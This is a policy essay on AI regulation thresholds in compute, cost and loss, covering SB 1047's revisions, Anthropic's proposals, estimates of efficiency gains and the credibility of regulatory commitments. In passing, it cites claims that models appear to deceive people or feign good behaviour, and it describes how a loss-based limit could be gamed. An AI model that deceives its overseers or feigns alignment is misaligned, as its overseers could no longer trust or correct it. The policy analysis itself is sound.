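Under the definitions used here, that is a principled revision carried out automatically, because the rule still covers the same abilities. The proposal also let developers claim an exemption for a model that performed no better than one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. Over time, this would have exempted developers of models well behind the leading ones. But they had to certify the claim under penalty of perjury and allow for what other people might do to the model after release. An open-source developer can know much less about that than a company that controls its own servers.

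In June 2024 Wiener removed the performance clause and added a cost condition, so that the bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, was dismayed that the law would now grow weaker over time as the price of computing fell, when the old wording would have made it stricter. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that 10^26 FLOP already cost about $70 million. At that price $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cost condition had become the real threshold. If the price halved by 2027, that threshold would rise to about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The thresholds in the April and June drafts would then differ by a factor of more than twenty, even though both drafts contained the figure 10^26.

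A threshold's effect can tighten or loosen even when the published number stays the same, so critics who watch only that number would miss the change. The direction depends on whether the drafters tied the threshold to ability or to money.

### Who answers for a modified model

Open-source developers objected most to the rules on derivatives, which are models that other people make by modifying a published one. Under the April draft, every modified copy counted as a derivative, and the original developer remained responsible for preventing critical harm from it. Mowshowitz agreed that this could have made anyone who released weights liable for largely different models that strangers trained from them.

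The June amendments to SB 1047 shifted responsibility for a model to anyone who fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original training compute. An Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The final text, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), also required the fine-tuning to cost at least $10 million, to keep hobbyists and small firms well below the threshold.

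The higher threshold for fine-tuning loosened the bill for people who modify models, but it left the original developer responsible for more of what they do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognised this problem in its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It compared leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens with OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. The first figure is about 65 million times the second. Somebody could therefore alter a model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of the compute that would make them responsible for it. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of changes.

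Another amendment addressed open-source developers' fear that they would have to shut down copies they no longer controlled. The June version limited the duty to copies the developer controlled. Mowshowitz thought this defeated the rule's purpose for open models, because nobody would have to be able to shut down a model once it was published.

### Who could have moved the numbers

The same Assembly committee proposed that a new state body should reset the compute thresholds every year from 2027, and gave reasons why they might need to be lowered or raised. As methods and data improve, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day be able to cause critical harm. Models trained with 10^26 FLOP might also prove harmless, and it would make little sense to test them rigorously once people were training models with a thousand times more compute. The committee's example of a yearly review considered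 changes in both directions, as Mowshowitz had wanted the Center for AI Policy's to do.

Only the Legislature could change the $100 million floor, so the body's power to lower the main threshold had almost no effect. A model had to exceed both the cost and compute thresholds to be covered, and $100 million already bought more than 10^26 FLOP. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would therefore not have added any models unless computing became more expensive. Andrew Ng's warning that officials could change thresholds arbitrarily did apply to the June draft's fine-tuning threshold, which had no cost floor. The $10 million condition in the final text largely met that objection. The final text also required a board to approve new figures and kept the old ones in force until the agency adopted replacements.

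In July 2024, Nathan Lambert, an open-model developer, called the version of SB 1047 with the $100 million condition "much more reasonable" in Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*. He still opposed the bill. He thought FLOP were hard to measure and a poor guide to what a model could do for its users, and that developers would respond to a limit on training by using more compute when the model runs. He also feared that liability for derivatives would make companies reluctant to release weights. His remaining objections were mostly about who would answer for harm, a question that a higher threshold postpones but does not resolve.

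*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), from the research lab Answer.AI, proposed that lawmakers regulate the deployment of models but not their release, which would have left no release threshold to change. Large companies such as OpenAI rarely release their strong models, so a rule about release affects them little, whereas they deploy models constantly through their products. The proposal would have removed the open-source movement's main fear, but it would not have satisfied people who worry that a release is irreversible.

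The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate agreed to the amended version by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he was concerned that the bill regulated models by size instead of by the risk of their use, and so would miss smaller models in dangerous settings. The veto was a victory for the bill's open-source opponents, but Newsom's argument could equally support a wider law or a narrower one. A regulator who took it seriously might start with smaller models than SB 1047 would have covered.

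### Anthropic's requests from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic is the best test case among the companies because its chief executive, Amodei, made the July 2026 offer and the company has published several requests to lawmakers. Interconnects reported that in June 2024 Amodei thought regulation like SB 1047 was premature and that the industry should first agree on company safety policies.

In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a law that would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies and a summary of their tests, and would protect whistleblowers. It suggested that a developer could count as large if, for example, it had annual revenue of around $100 million or spent around $1 billion on research and capital, and said these thresholds should be reviewed periodically. The proposal would not have let the government test a model or block its release.

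In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047, and Newsom signed SB 53 later that month. The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic called 10^26 an acceptable starting point but warned that it might leave out some powerful models, so readers of the endorsement could see that the company might later ask for a lower threshold.

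A June 2026 proposal combined a 10^25 FLOP threshold with a revenue or research-spending test. It also included mandatory testing and the possibility of letting the government block a release.

The duties tightened far more than the threshold did. A closed developer whose release is blocked might be able to add safeguards and release the model later. An open developer can't solve the problem this way, because users can remove the safeguards, so a power to block releases could keep some open models from ever being published. Such a law could therefore ban particular open-weight models, which neither of Anthropic's 2025 requests would have done. Amodei's statement in July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models as such was still true.

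The tenfold drop in the compute threshold matters less than it appears to, because the company-size condition stayed in place. Even its revenue figure of $500 million was higher than the one in the July 2025 examples. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so the June proposal's 10^25 test would catch such a model but SB 53's 10^26 test would not. The June proposal would have covered Meta, which spends far more on research than the proposal's $1 billion a year, but not a university or startup that trained the same model. A company large enough to meet the size condition has often trained something above 10^26 already, so the change mostly adds its smaller models. Those can be the ones that open-source users get, since a company may keep its best model private and publish a smaller one, as *What policy makers need to know about AI* observed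 of Google.

Anthropic's justification changed less than its request. In 2025 it asked for transparency because of the danger of catastrophic harm, and the cyber, biological and alignment risks Amodei listed in 2026 are part of the same concern. In between, the company had built a model whose hacking abilities alarmed the government. At least for the testing duty, that looks more like a principled revision than moving the goalposts. The move from 10^26 to 10^25 needs a separate argument about how much ability developers now get from a given amount of compute.

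Critics remained wary even when the size thresholds were very high. In 2026 a federal bill proposed a full licensing scheme only for companies with very large revenue and AI spending. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that the first analysis he saw, by someone who had asked Anthropic's model Fable about the bill, concluded that it did not kill open source, "but the regulator could move the thresholds".

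### The changes together

The table lists the changes most relevant to open models, including the federal rules that the Trump administration revoked and the review system it later built.

| When | Who | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Center for AI Policy | Dropped its training-data criterion and promised to exempt existing open models | Looser | Commenters' objections; existing models could not be recalled |
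| By January 2024 | Center for AI Policy | Raised its MMLU threshold from 70% to 85% | Looser | Wanted the "lightest touch" |
| February 2024 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Co-sponsored a bill at 10^26 FLOP, after the centre had proposed 10^23 | Looser | The bill was for models more advanced than any then known |
| April 2024 | Center for AI Policy | Proposed monthly tests from 10^24 FLOP and a yearly review of adequacy | Tighter for mid-sized models | Such models had a small chance of gaining dangerous abilities |
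| June 2024 | Senator Wiener | Removed SB 1047's performance clause and added the $100 million floor | Looser | To confine the bill to very expensive models |
| June 2024 | Assembly committee | Let a state body reset SB 1047's compute figures from 2027 | Either way | Small models might become dangerous and large ones prove harmless |
| June to August 2024 | California lawmakers | Made people who fine-tune a model heavily responsible for it, then added a $10 million floor | Looser for most people who modify models | Responsibility should follow whoever does the substantial training |
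| September 2024 | Governor Newsom | Vetoed SB 1047 | Looser | Size is a poor measure of risk |
| January 2025 | President Trump | Revoked the 2023 order with its 10^26 reporting threshold | Looser | Barriers to innovation |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department | Rescinded planned export controls on model weights | Looser | Burden on American companies |
| September 2025 | California | Enacted SB 53 at 10^26 FLOP | Tighter than no law, looser than SB 1047 | Transparency about catastrophic risks |
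| June 2026 | Anthropic | Proposed 10^25 FLOP, mandatory testing and a possible power to block | Tighter | Cyber, biological and alignment risks |
| June to August 2026 | White House | Set up voluntary reviews with a classified threshold, exempting open models | Tighter for closed models only | Advanced hacking abilities |

Eight of the thirteen changes loosened a rule or a proposal, all before June 2025. The two clearest tightenings came in 2026, after model capabilities rose sharply. This pattern fits poorly with the claim that thresholds only ever tighten. It fits better with the view that politicians ease restrictions when the danger seems remote and tighten them when a new model frightens them. But thirteen changes are too few to establish a rule, and they are not independent, since three come from one lobbying group and four from the fight over a single California bill.

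The table has the least evidence about the period that open-source advocates fear most, after a law exists and officials have the staff and powers to enforce it. Most of the entries are drafts, vetoes or repeals. No entry shows an authority lowering a compute threshold that was already in force, but authorities have had little time to do so. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and Trump abolished the 2023 federal reporting rule after about fifteen months.

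Safety groups themselves loosened the threshold in the first three cases, and two of those changes were concessions or corrections by a single organisation. Politicians made the rest, often after heavy lobbying by the industry and open-source developers. In June 2024 Mowshowitz blamed industry lobbyists and exaggerated claims for the weakening of SB 1047. If he was right, the bill's $100 million floor is evidence that open-source advocates can win concessions by opposing a bill, but only weak evidence that safety advocates would have offered them unprompted.

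## Falling training costs as a reason to lower compute thresholds

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal set its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. Safety advocates can defend such a cut without changing the purpose of the rule, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The size of the cut this justifies depends on how fast training is becoming more efficient, and published estimates of that rate differ about thirtyfold.

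### The arithmetic

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes F0 FLOP today, and that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor g each year. After t years, the same ability takes

F(t) = F0 / g^t

If F0 is 10^26 FLOP and g is 3, training a model with the ability takes 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two. A law that kept its threshold at 10^26 would then miss a developer who built an equally dangerous model with a ninth of the compute. To keep covering that ability, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold by the same factor.

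The result is close to the gap between SB 53 and the 2026 proposal, but Anthropic does not claim to have used this formula. It based its criteria on its "current understanding of training requirements" for potentially dangerous models and wrote only that the FLOP needed to train such models "may fall" over time.

The match also depends on the starting date. President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023, and adjusting it for 32 months of threefold yearly gains would give about 5 × 10^24 by June 2026. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and adjusting its threshold for nine months of gains would give about 4.4 × 10^25. An advocate who can choose the starting date can therefore justify a number well above or well below 10^25.

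The formula also depends on F0 being right. Lawmakers first chose 10^26 when no known model had reached it, so nobody had tested what such a model could do. If 10^26 was too strict, dividing it by nine gives a threshold that is too strict by the same proportion.

### Where the factor of three comes from

The usual source for g is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study led by the research group Epoch AI. They collected perplexity results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. They started from a known scaling law, under which prediction errors shrink in a regular way as developers add parameters and training data. They then assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and piece of data count for more every year, and found the growth rates that best fit the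 results.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so savings on the two multiply. If the parameters and data a developer needs each halve every 16 months, the compute halves every eight months. Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction per year, which people round to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

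The study ends in 2023 and measures how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can help someone make a pathogen. It also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers have since improved models greatly through the later stages.

More recent estimates vary. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year and another study's figure of about threefold, based on the falling prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly gain at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, and notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

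The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety group that wants an international halt to advanced AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the smallest amount of compute that any developer had needed to reach each level on an index of model ability. On average, using weights chosen by judgement, that minimum fell about sixtyfold a year. A commenter on the forum copy, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, thought that 60 was too high, but that 3 was too low because it ignores distillation and later-stage training.

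The catch-up rate is arguably the right one to use for a danger threshold. The best open models trail the best closed ones, so regulators want to know how cheaply a follower can reproduce an ability that a leader already has. But the catch-up rate also has the weakest evidence.

Experiments with small models give much lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public recipes and text datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Together, these gains multiplied efficiency by about 44 over six years, or about 1.9 times a year.

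In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found a similar shortfall. Ho and colleagues' work implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach's group could account for less than a hundredfold at small scale. Much of the difference seems to come from methods that improve efficiency only in large training runs. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers: one design is 1.1 times as efficient as another at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25.

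The table applies these estimates to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly gain (g) | Threshold after two years | Time for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
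| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |
| Epoch AI's upper range | 10 | 10^24 | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The figure in the last row is below even the 10^23 FLOP threshold that the Center for AI Safety proposed in 2023. A regulator free to pick any published estimate could therefore justify almost any threshold.

An annual factor of 3 remains defensible for pretraining large models, but it describes the years up to 2023, and one constant rate can't be right at every scale. If gains are smaller for small runs, a threshold divided by 3 each year will soon fall faster than the compute needed to reach the same ability. After ten years the threshold would be 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, far less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

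Progress is also uneven. In a 2025 draft of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues traced 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to a single design change, the move to the transformer architecture that modern language models use. A rule that tightened automatically every year would tighten even in years when nobody had found anything new.

### A fixed threshold catches more models each year

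Developers have also been spending far more on training. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or five times SB 53's threshold. A threshold that no model once met can cover dozens of models within a few years, many of them ordinary.

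Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed compute thresholds. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow by a median of about 4.1 times a year and assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They divided that training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. When they tested this method on 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell inside its 90% ranges. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

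| Year | Total models above 10^25 FLOP | Total models above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

By this forecast, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 at the end of 2026 would roughly triple the number of models above it. The number of models a law covers could differ, since the law may exclude models sold only in other countries or include companies that modify someone else's model. Anthropic's proposal would cover fewer models because of its company-size condition. Kumar and Manning's medians are more likely to be too low than too high because they used a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones.

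They warn that growth on this scale could overwhelm regulators and burden too many developers. They propose either lighter duties for less risky models, with more staff for the regulator, or a narrower scope. The last column of the table shows one possible narrower scope, a rule that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. Such a rule would catch about 15 new models a year, and its threshold would rise as the largest models grow.

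Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants early warning of new abilities should raise it as the leading developers use more compute. If the aim is to keep a known pathogen-making ability out of circulation, the regulator should lower the threshold as that ability takes less compute to train, even if more and more models exceed it. Lawmakers have seldom said which purpose they had in mind, so safety advocates can cite efficiency whenever they want a lower threshold, and developers can cite the growing number of models above it whenever they want a higher one.

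### How abilities spread to smaller developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why both trends occur together. They combine better algorithms and cheaper chips into one measure, performance per dollar of training compute. When it improves, any given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, and each developer gets a better model for the same money. They call these the access effect and the performance effect.

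In one illustration, nobody can at first train a model that has an unnamed "Capability X". Later the biggest spenders can, then a mid-sized company, and finally an individual, by which time the biggest spenders have moved on to stronger models. Training costs can fall steeply. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Cheaper chips add to the effect of g. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles about every two years. Combined with threefold algorithmic gains each year, that would cut the cost of an ability from $100 million to about $5.6 million in two years. A threshold in dollars, such as the $100 million floor in SB 1047, would stop covering models with a given dangerous ability even sooner than one in FLOP.

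The performance effect poses a harder problem for open-source advocates. Suppose a startup trains one open model a year with 10^25 FLOP and never increases its budget. If g is 3, its model will match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP after about two years. If that level of capability is dangerous, a threshold that tracks it perfectly will then cover the startup, even though neither the startup's budget nor the regulator's standard of danger has changed. Developers who accept conditional openness on the understanding that models trained with modest compute will stay unrestricted have to expect those models to become dangerous eventually, unless the dangerous level rises too.

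Pilz and colleagues think oversight of the biggest spenders can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and they don't conclude that regulators should keep lowering thresholds indefinitely as training costs fall. They think governments should use the time before an ability spreads to prepare for it. Publishing a model's weights ends that time at once, so they favour giving strong models only to responsible researchers. They also note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. Some specialised biological tools may therefore be dangerous at amounts of compute too small for any general threshold to sensibly cover.

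### What training compute leaves out

Distillation makes a model's training compute a less reliable guide to its ability. A small developer who trains a model on a stronger model's answers gets some of the benefit of the compute that went into the stronger model, but a FLOP count for the small model need not include that compute. Regulators could lower the threshold enough to cover such models, but it would then also cover every harmless model trained with the same small amount of compute. Testing what a model can do would serve the same purpose while restricting fewer harmless models.

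The computing used to run a model causes a similar problem for compute thresholds. Reasoning models learn, mostly through reinforcement learning late in training, to work through a problem at length before they answer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining results were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

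A stronger model can even take less compute to train than a weaker one. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than the weaker GPT-4.5 because it had found that extra compute improved models more in the later stages of training. A compute threshold set between the two amounts would have covered only GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected later models to use more compute again.

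The effect is larger for open models because their users decide how long a model works on a problem, and running a model for longer gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per unit of text for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A published model that was too expensive to run for a week on one hacking problem may become affordable a year later. Its training compute stays the same after release, so no change to a FLOP threshold could account for the falling price of running it.

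### Faster progress in 2026

The efficiency estimates may already be out of date. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which, like the closely related measure perplexity, falls as models predict text better. Two days later Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

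This doesn't mean that g has risen sevenfold, because loss falls when developers use more compute as well as when they use it better, and the curve alone can't separate the two. A mundane explanation, from gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then applied two years of saved-up research and spare compute within a few months. If so, the recent rate partly reflects catching up and may not last. Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thinks the acceleration is real, but he reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

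Broader measures of ability have not jumped in the same way either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December on why two capability indices stayed on trend while the loss figures departed from their own trend. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output. A regulator who cut a threshold sevenfold faster because of the November figures would be relying on the measure that moved most.

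*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed basing shared safety standards on loss itself. Developers would agree not to train past a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. Pachocki had the leading companies in mind, but the idea matters for open models because a loss threshold automatically accounts for improvements in pretraining. A developer who reached the same loss with less compute would still be at the threshold, and nobody would need to estimate g.

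In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica summarises the worry that a limit on pretraining would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

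*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports a loss limit but shows how easily a developer could evade it. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinitely bad perplexity but could still be extremely capable. The paper calls for a third party to adjudicate and competent auditors to look for subtler tricks. Larsen, who set the Center for AI Policy's thresholds in 2023, has thus moved towards measuring performance, though the three would still combine this with other limits.

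### Better defences could raise the threshold

The formula treats the dangerous level of ability as fixed, but danger also depends on how well people can protect themselves, which AI helps them do. A model that finds flaws in software from 2024 may find very few in software from 2027 if defenders have used stronger models to fix them. The compute needed for a dangerous model could then rise even as the compute needed for any particular ability falls.

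The formula can account for better defences. Let h be the factor by which they increase, each year, the compute a dangerous model would need if algorithms did not improve. The threshold then becomes F0 × (h/g)^t. With g at 3 and h at 2, a threshold of 10^26 falls to 4.4 × 10^25 in two years, instead of 1.1 × 10^25 without better defences. If h equals g, the threshold stays the same, and if h is 4, it rises to 1.8 × 10^26. These values of h are only illustrations, because h is much harder to estimate than g. It depends on how quickly hospitals, software companies and laboratories adopt new protections.

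Pilz and colleagues expect defence to work better in some fields than others. Big developers can use their stronger models to find software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models. In biology, even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. So h might be high for hacking and close to 1 for pathogens, and a regulator who used a single compute threshold for both would have to set it for the more dangerous field. Open-source advocates who want credit for better cyber defences therefore have a reason to ask for separate thresholds, which only ability tests can provide.

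The UK AI Security Institute has measured a narrowing gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks. The smaller gap also gives defenders less time to use the stronger closed models before comparable open ones arrive.

The second half of Anthropic's framework is in effect a programme to raise h, although Anthropic doesn't describe it that way. Anthropic asks governments to pay for measures that make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, whatever the source of the attacker's ability. These include screening gene-synthesis orders, early warning systems and securing open-source software, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic warns that the most important of these investments take years, and admits that its plans against loss of control are far less developed. But the framework's provisions on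 scope mention only that the FLOP needed for dangerous models may fall. If the programme succeeded, some thresholds ought to rise, and a critic could fairly ask Anthropic to say so.

### Telling a principled cut from a pretext

Four things would let outsiders check whether a cut in a compute threshold is a principled revision.

If officials announce in advance a formula for lowering the threshold, they can't time a cut to follow a release they dislike. The announcement would have to fix the starting date, the starting number, the value of g and who estimates it, because each can change the result severalfold. It should also limit how far the formula can lower the threshold before someone checks it against real models, since the gains are smaller at small scale. Even if the formula is wrong, developers can plan for it and challenge it before it affects them, and everyone can see if officials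 replace it just after an unwelcome release.

A fixed reference capability keeps the definition of danger constant when the compute threshold changes. The performance clause in the April 2024 draft of SB 1047 aimed to do this by using 2024 models as its reference. A specific hazard would be a better reference, such as how much a model helps a novice with particular steps in making a pathogen, with a set budget for running it. If officials want to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, they should be able to point to a model trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP that does as well on the hazard tests as the reference model. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies dozens of models between the two figures by the end of 2026, so there should be candidates. If the candidate is an open model, outsiders can repeat the test.

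That is possible only if officials publish their evidence. They may have to keep the pathogen questions secret, but they can publish the models they compared, the scores, the compute estimates and the uncertainty in each. The classified threshold in the White House's 2026 order does not meet this condition, whatever its number is. Officials should also report evidence against lowering the threshold, including low estimates of g such as Patel and Han's.

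Willingness to raise the threshold is the hardest sign of good faith to fake over time. An authority that lowers the threshold because dangerous models take less compute to train should also raise it when better defences or years of harmless use show that the dangerous level has risen. Before any cut, critics can ask what finding would lead the authority to raise the threshold, then check whether it does so when that finding arrives. The one-sided yearly review in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have done badly on this test. A regulator may still have a good reason to raise a threshold slowly. Larsen and colleagues point out that developers keep making discoveries while a limit holds them back, and could use them all at once when it loosens.

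Anthropic's 10^25 figure meets these tests only in part. The framework specifies the kinds of catastrophe it covers and calls for a review at least once a year, with outside input and safeguards against overbroad discretion. But it gives no formula, reference model or published comparison to show that models trained with 10^25 FLOP now have the capabilities the old threshold was meant to catch. The efficiency estimates make it plausible that the cut was a principled revision, but a developer who doubted Anthropic's motives could not use the framework to check.

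## Why today's advocates cannot bind tomorrow's regulators

Safety advocates who promise to respect a threshold can't guarantee that officials will respect it too. Even if Anthropic published the formula and reference model that its 10^25 figure lacks, an open-source developer would still have to guess who would apply them in 2030.

### Who would have to keep the promise

Advocates propose thresholds, but officials decide on them, as the rewriting and veto of SB 1047 showed. An advocate's promise not to ask for a lower threshold has some value because officials often act on what outside groups request. But that promise does not bind officials, who can still lower the threshold.

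No advocate can promise on behalf of the others either. Greenblatt would tolerate far more dangerous open models than the Center for AI Policy would have. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, argues that companies should pause because AI models have now met or nearly met conditions that readers might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive people or to feign good behaviour, though nobody made that promise in 2020. A developer who had accepted one group's threshold could still face demands for restrictions from another group, based on a rule written afterwards. Even an agreement among all the existing groups would not cover a group founded next year.

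Even if advocates ran the government, they generally could not bind their successors, because a legislature can repeal what an earlier one enacted. Suppose Congress set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and required a two-thirds vote to lower it. A later Congress could repeal that requirement by an ordinary majority, with the president's signature, and lower the threshold in the same bill.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002) that legislatures should be allowed to bind their successors. They found no good basis in the US Constitution for prohibiting this, and noted that legislatures already tie their successors' hands by taking on debt, for example. The law professors John C. Roberts (not the chief justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that the Constitution forbids it, and that entrenchment would let a majority go on governing after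 voters had replaced it. The traditional view that legislatures cannot bind their successors still prevails, so a developer could not count on a court to enforce the two-thirds clause.

Open-source advocates might regret getting a threshold entrenched in law. If Congress had entrenched the 10^23 FLOP threshold that the Center for AI Safety proposed in 2023, a later majority that thought it far too strict would have had to keep it. Safety advocates have the opposite worry, that a clause meant to stop officials from tightening the threshold arbitrarily can also stop them from tightening it for good reason.

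### Why sincere people break promises

A government can sincerely announce a plan and later have good reason to abandon it, even if its aims haven't changed. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem, called time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government promises inventors a temporary monopoly through patents because it wants inventions. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, so the government is tempted to cancel the patent. Inventors who expect this will invent less. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a government can do better by following a fixed rule than by choosing whatever looks best at each moment.

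Conditional openness could fail in the same way. Suppose officials promise a generous threshold to persuade open-model companies to accept testing. The companies explain their methods to the testers and help to build the benchmarks. Officials then have most of what they wanted, so they lose little by lowering the threshold if a senator asks why some unpopular model is exempt. This could happen even if they never lied. But governments want more inventions, so they rarely cancel patents, and a government that wants more open models has a similar reason to keep its promise.

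Many of the policy changes developers fear aren't time inconsistency in this strict sense. President Trump revoked President Biden's reporting threshold because he wanted a different policy, and new evidence can give an official good reason to change a policy. A developer who has to withdraw a product loses the same amount whatever the reason for the change.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises not to, and may even mean it, but both of them know he will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who can then expose him if he talks. The promise becomes believable because the victim now has a reason to keep it.

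Safety advocates need a way to make an irreversible commitment if they want open-source developers to rely on them. Developers can already make one by publishing a model's weights, but no official can do anything so final. The closest an official can come is to promise to leave published models alone, and officials could still break that promise by forbidding companies to host or use those models.

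### When the offer is worth accepting

Let B be what a developer gains by accepting a regime with a danger threshold, p the chance that officials later tighten it, and L what the developer would lose if they did. The developer should accept if

B > p × L

Suppose a company expects the regime to bring in $30 million, mostly from customers who want a model that has passed an official test. If officials later tightened the threshold enough to stop it publishing its best models, it would lose $100 million. The company should accept the regime only if it thinks the chance of tightening is below 30%.

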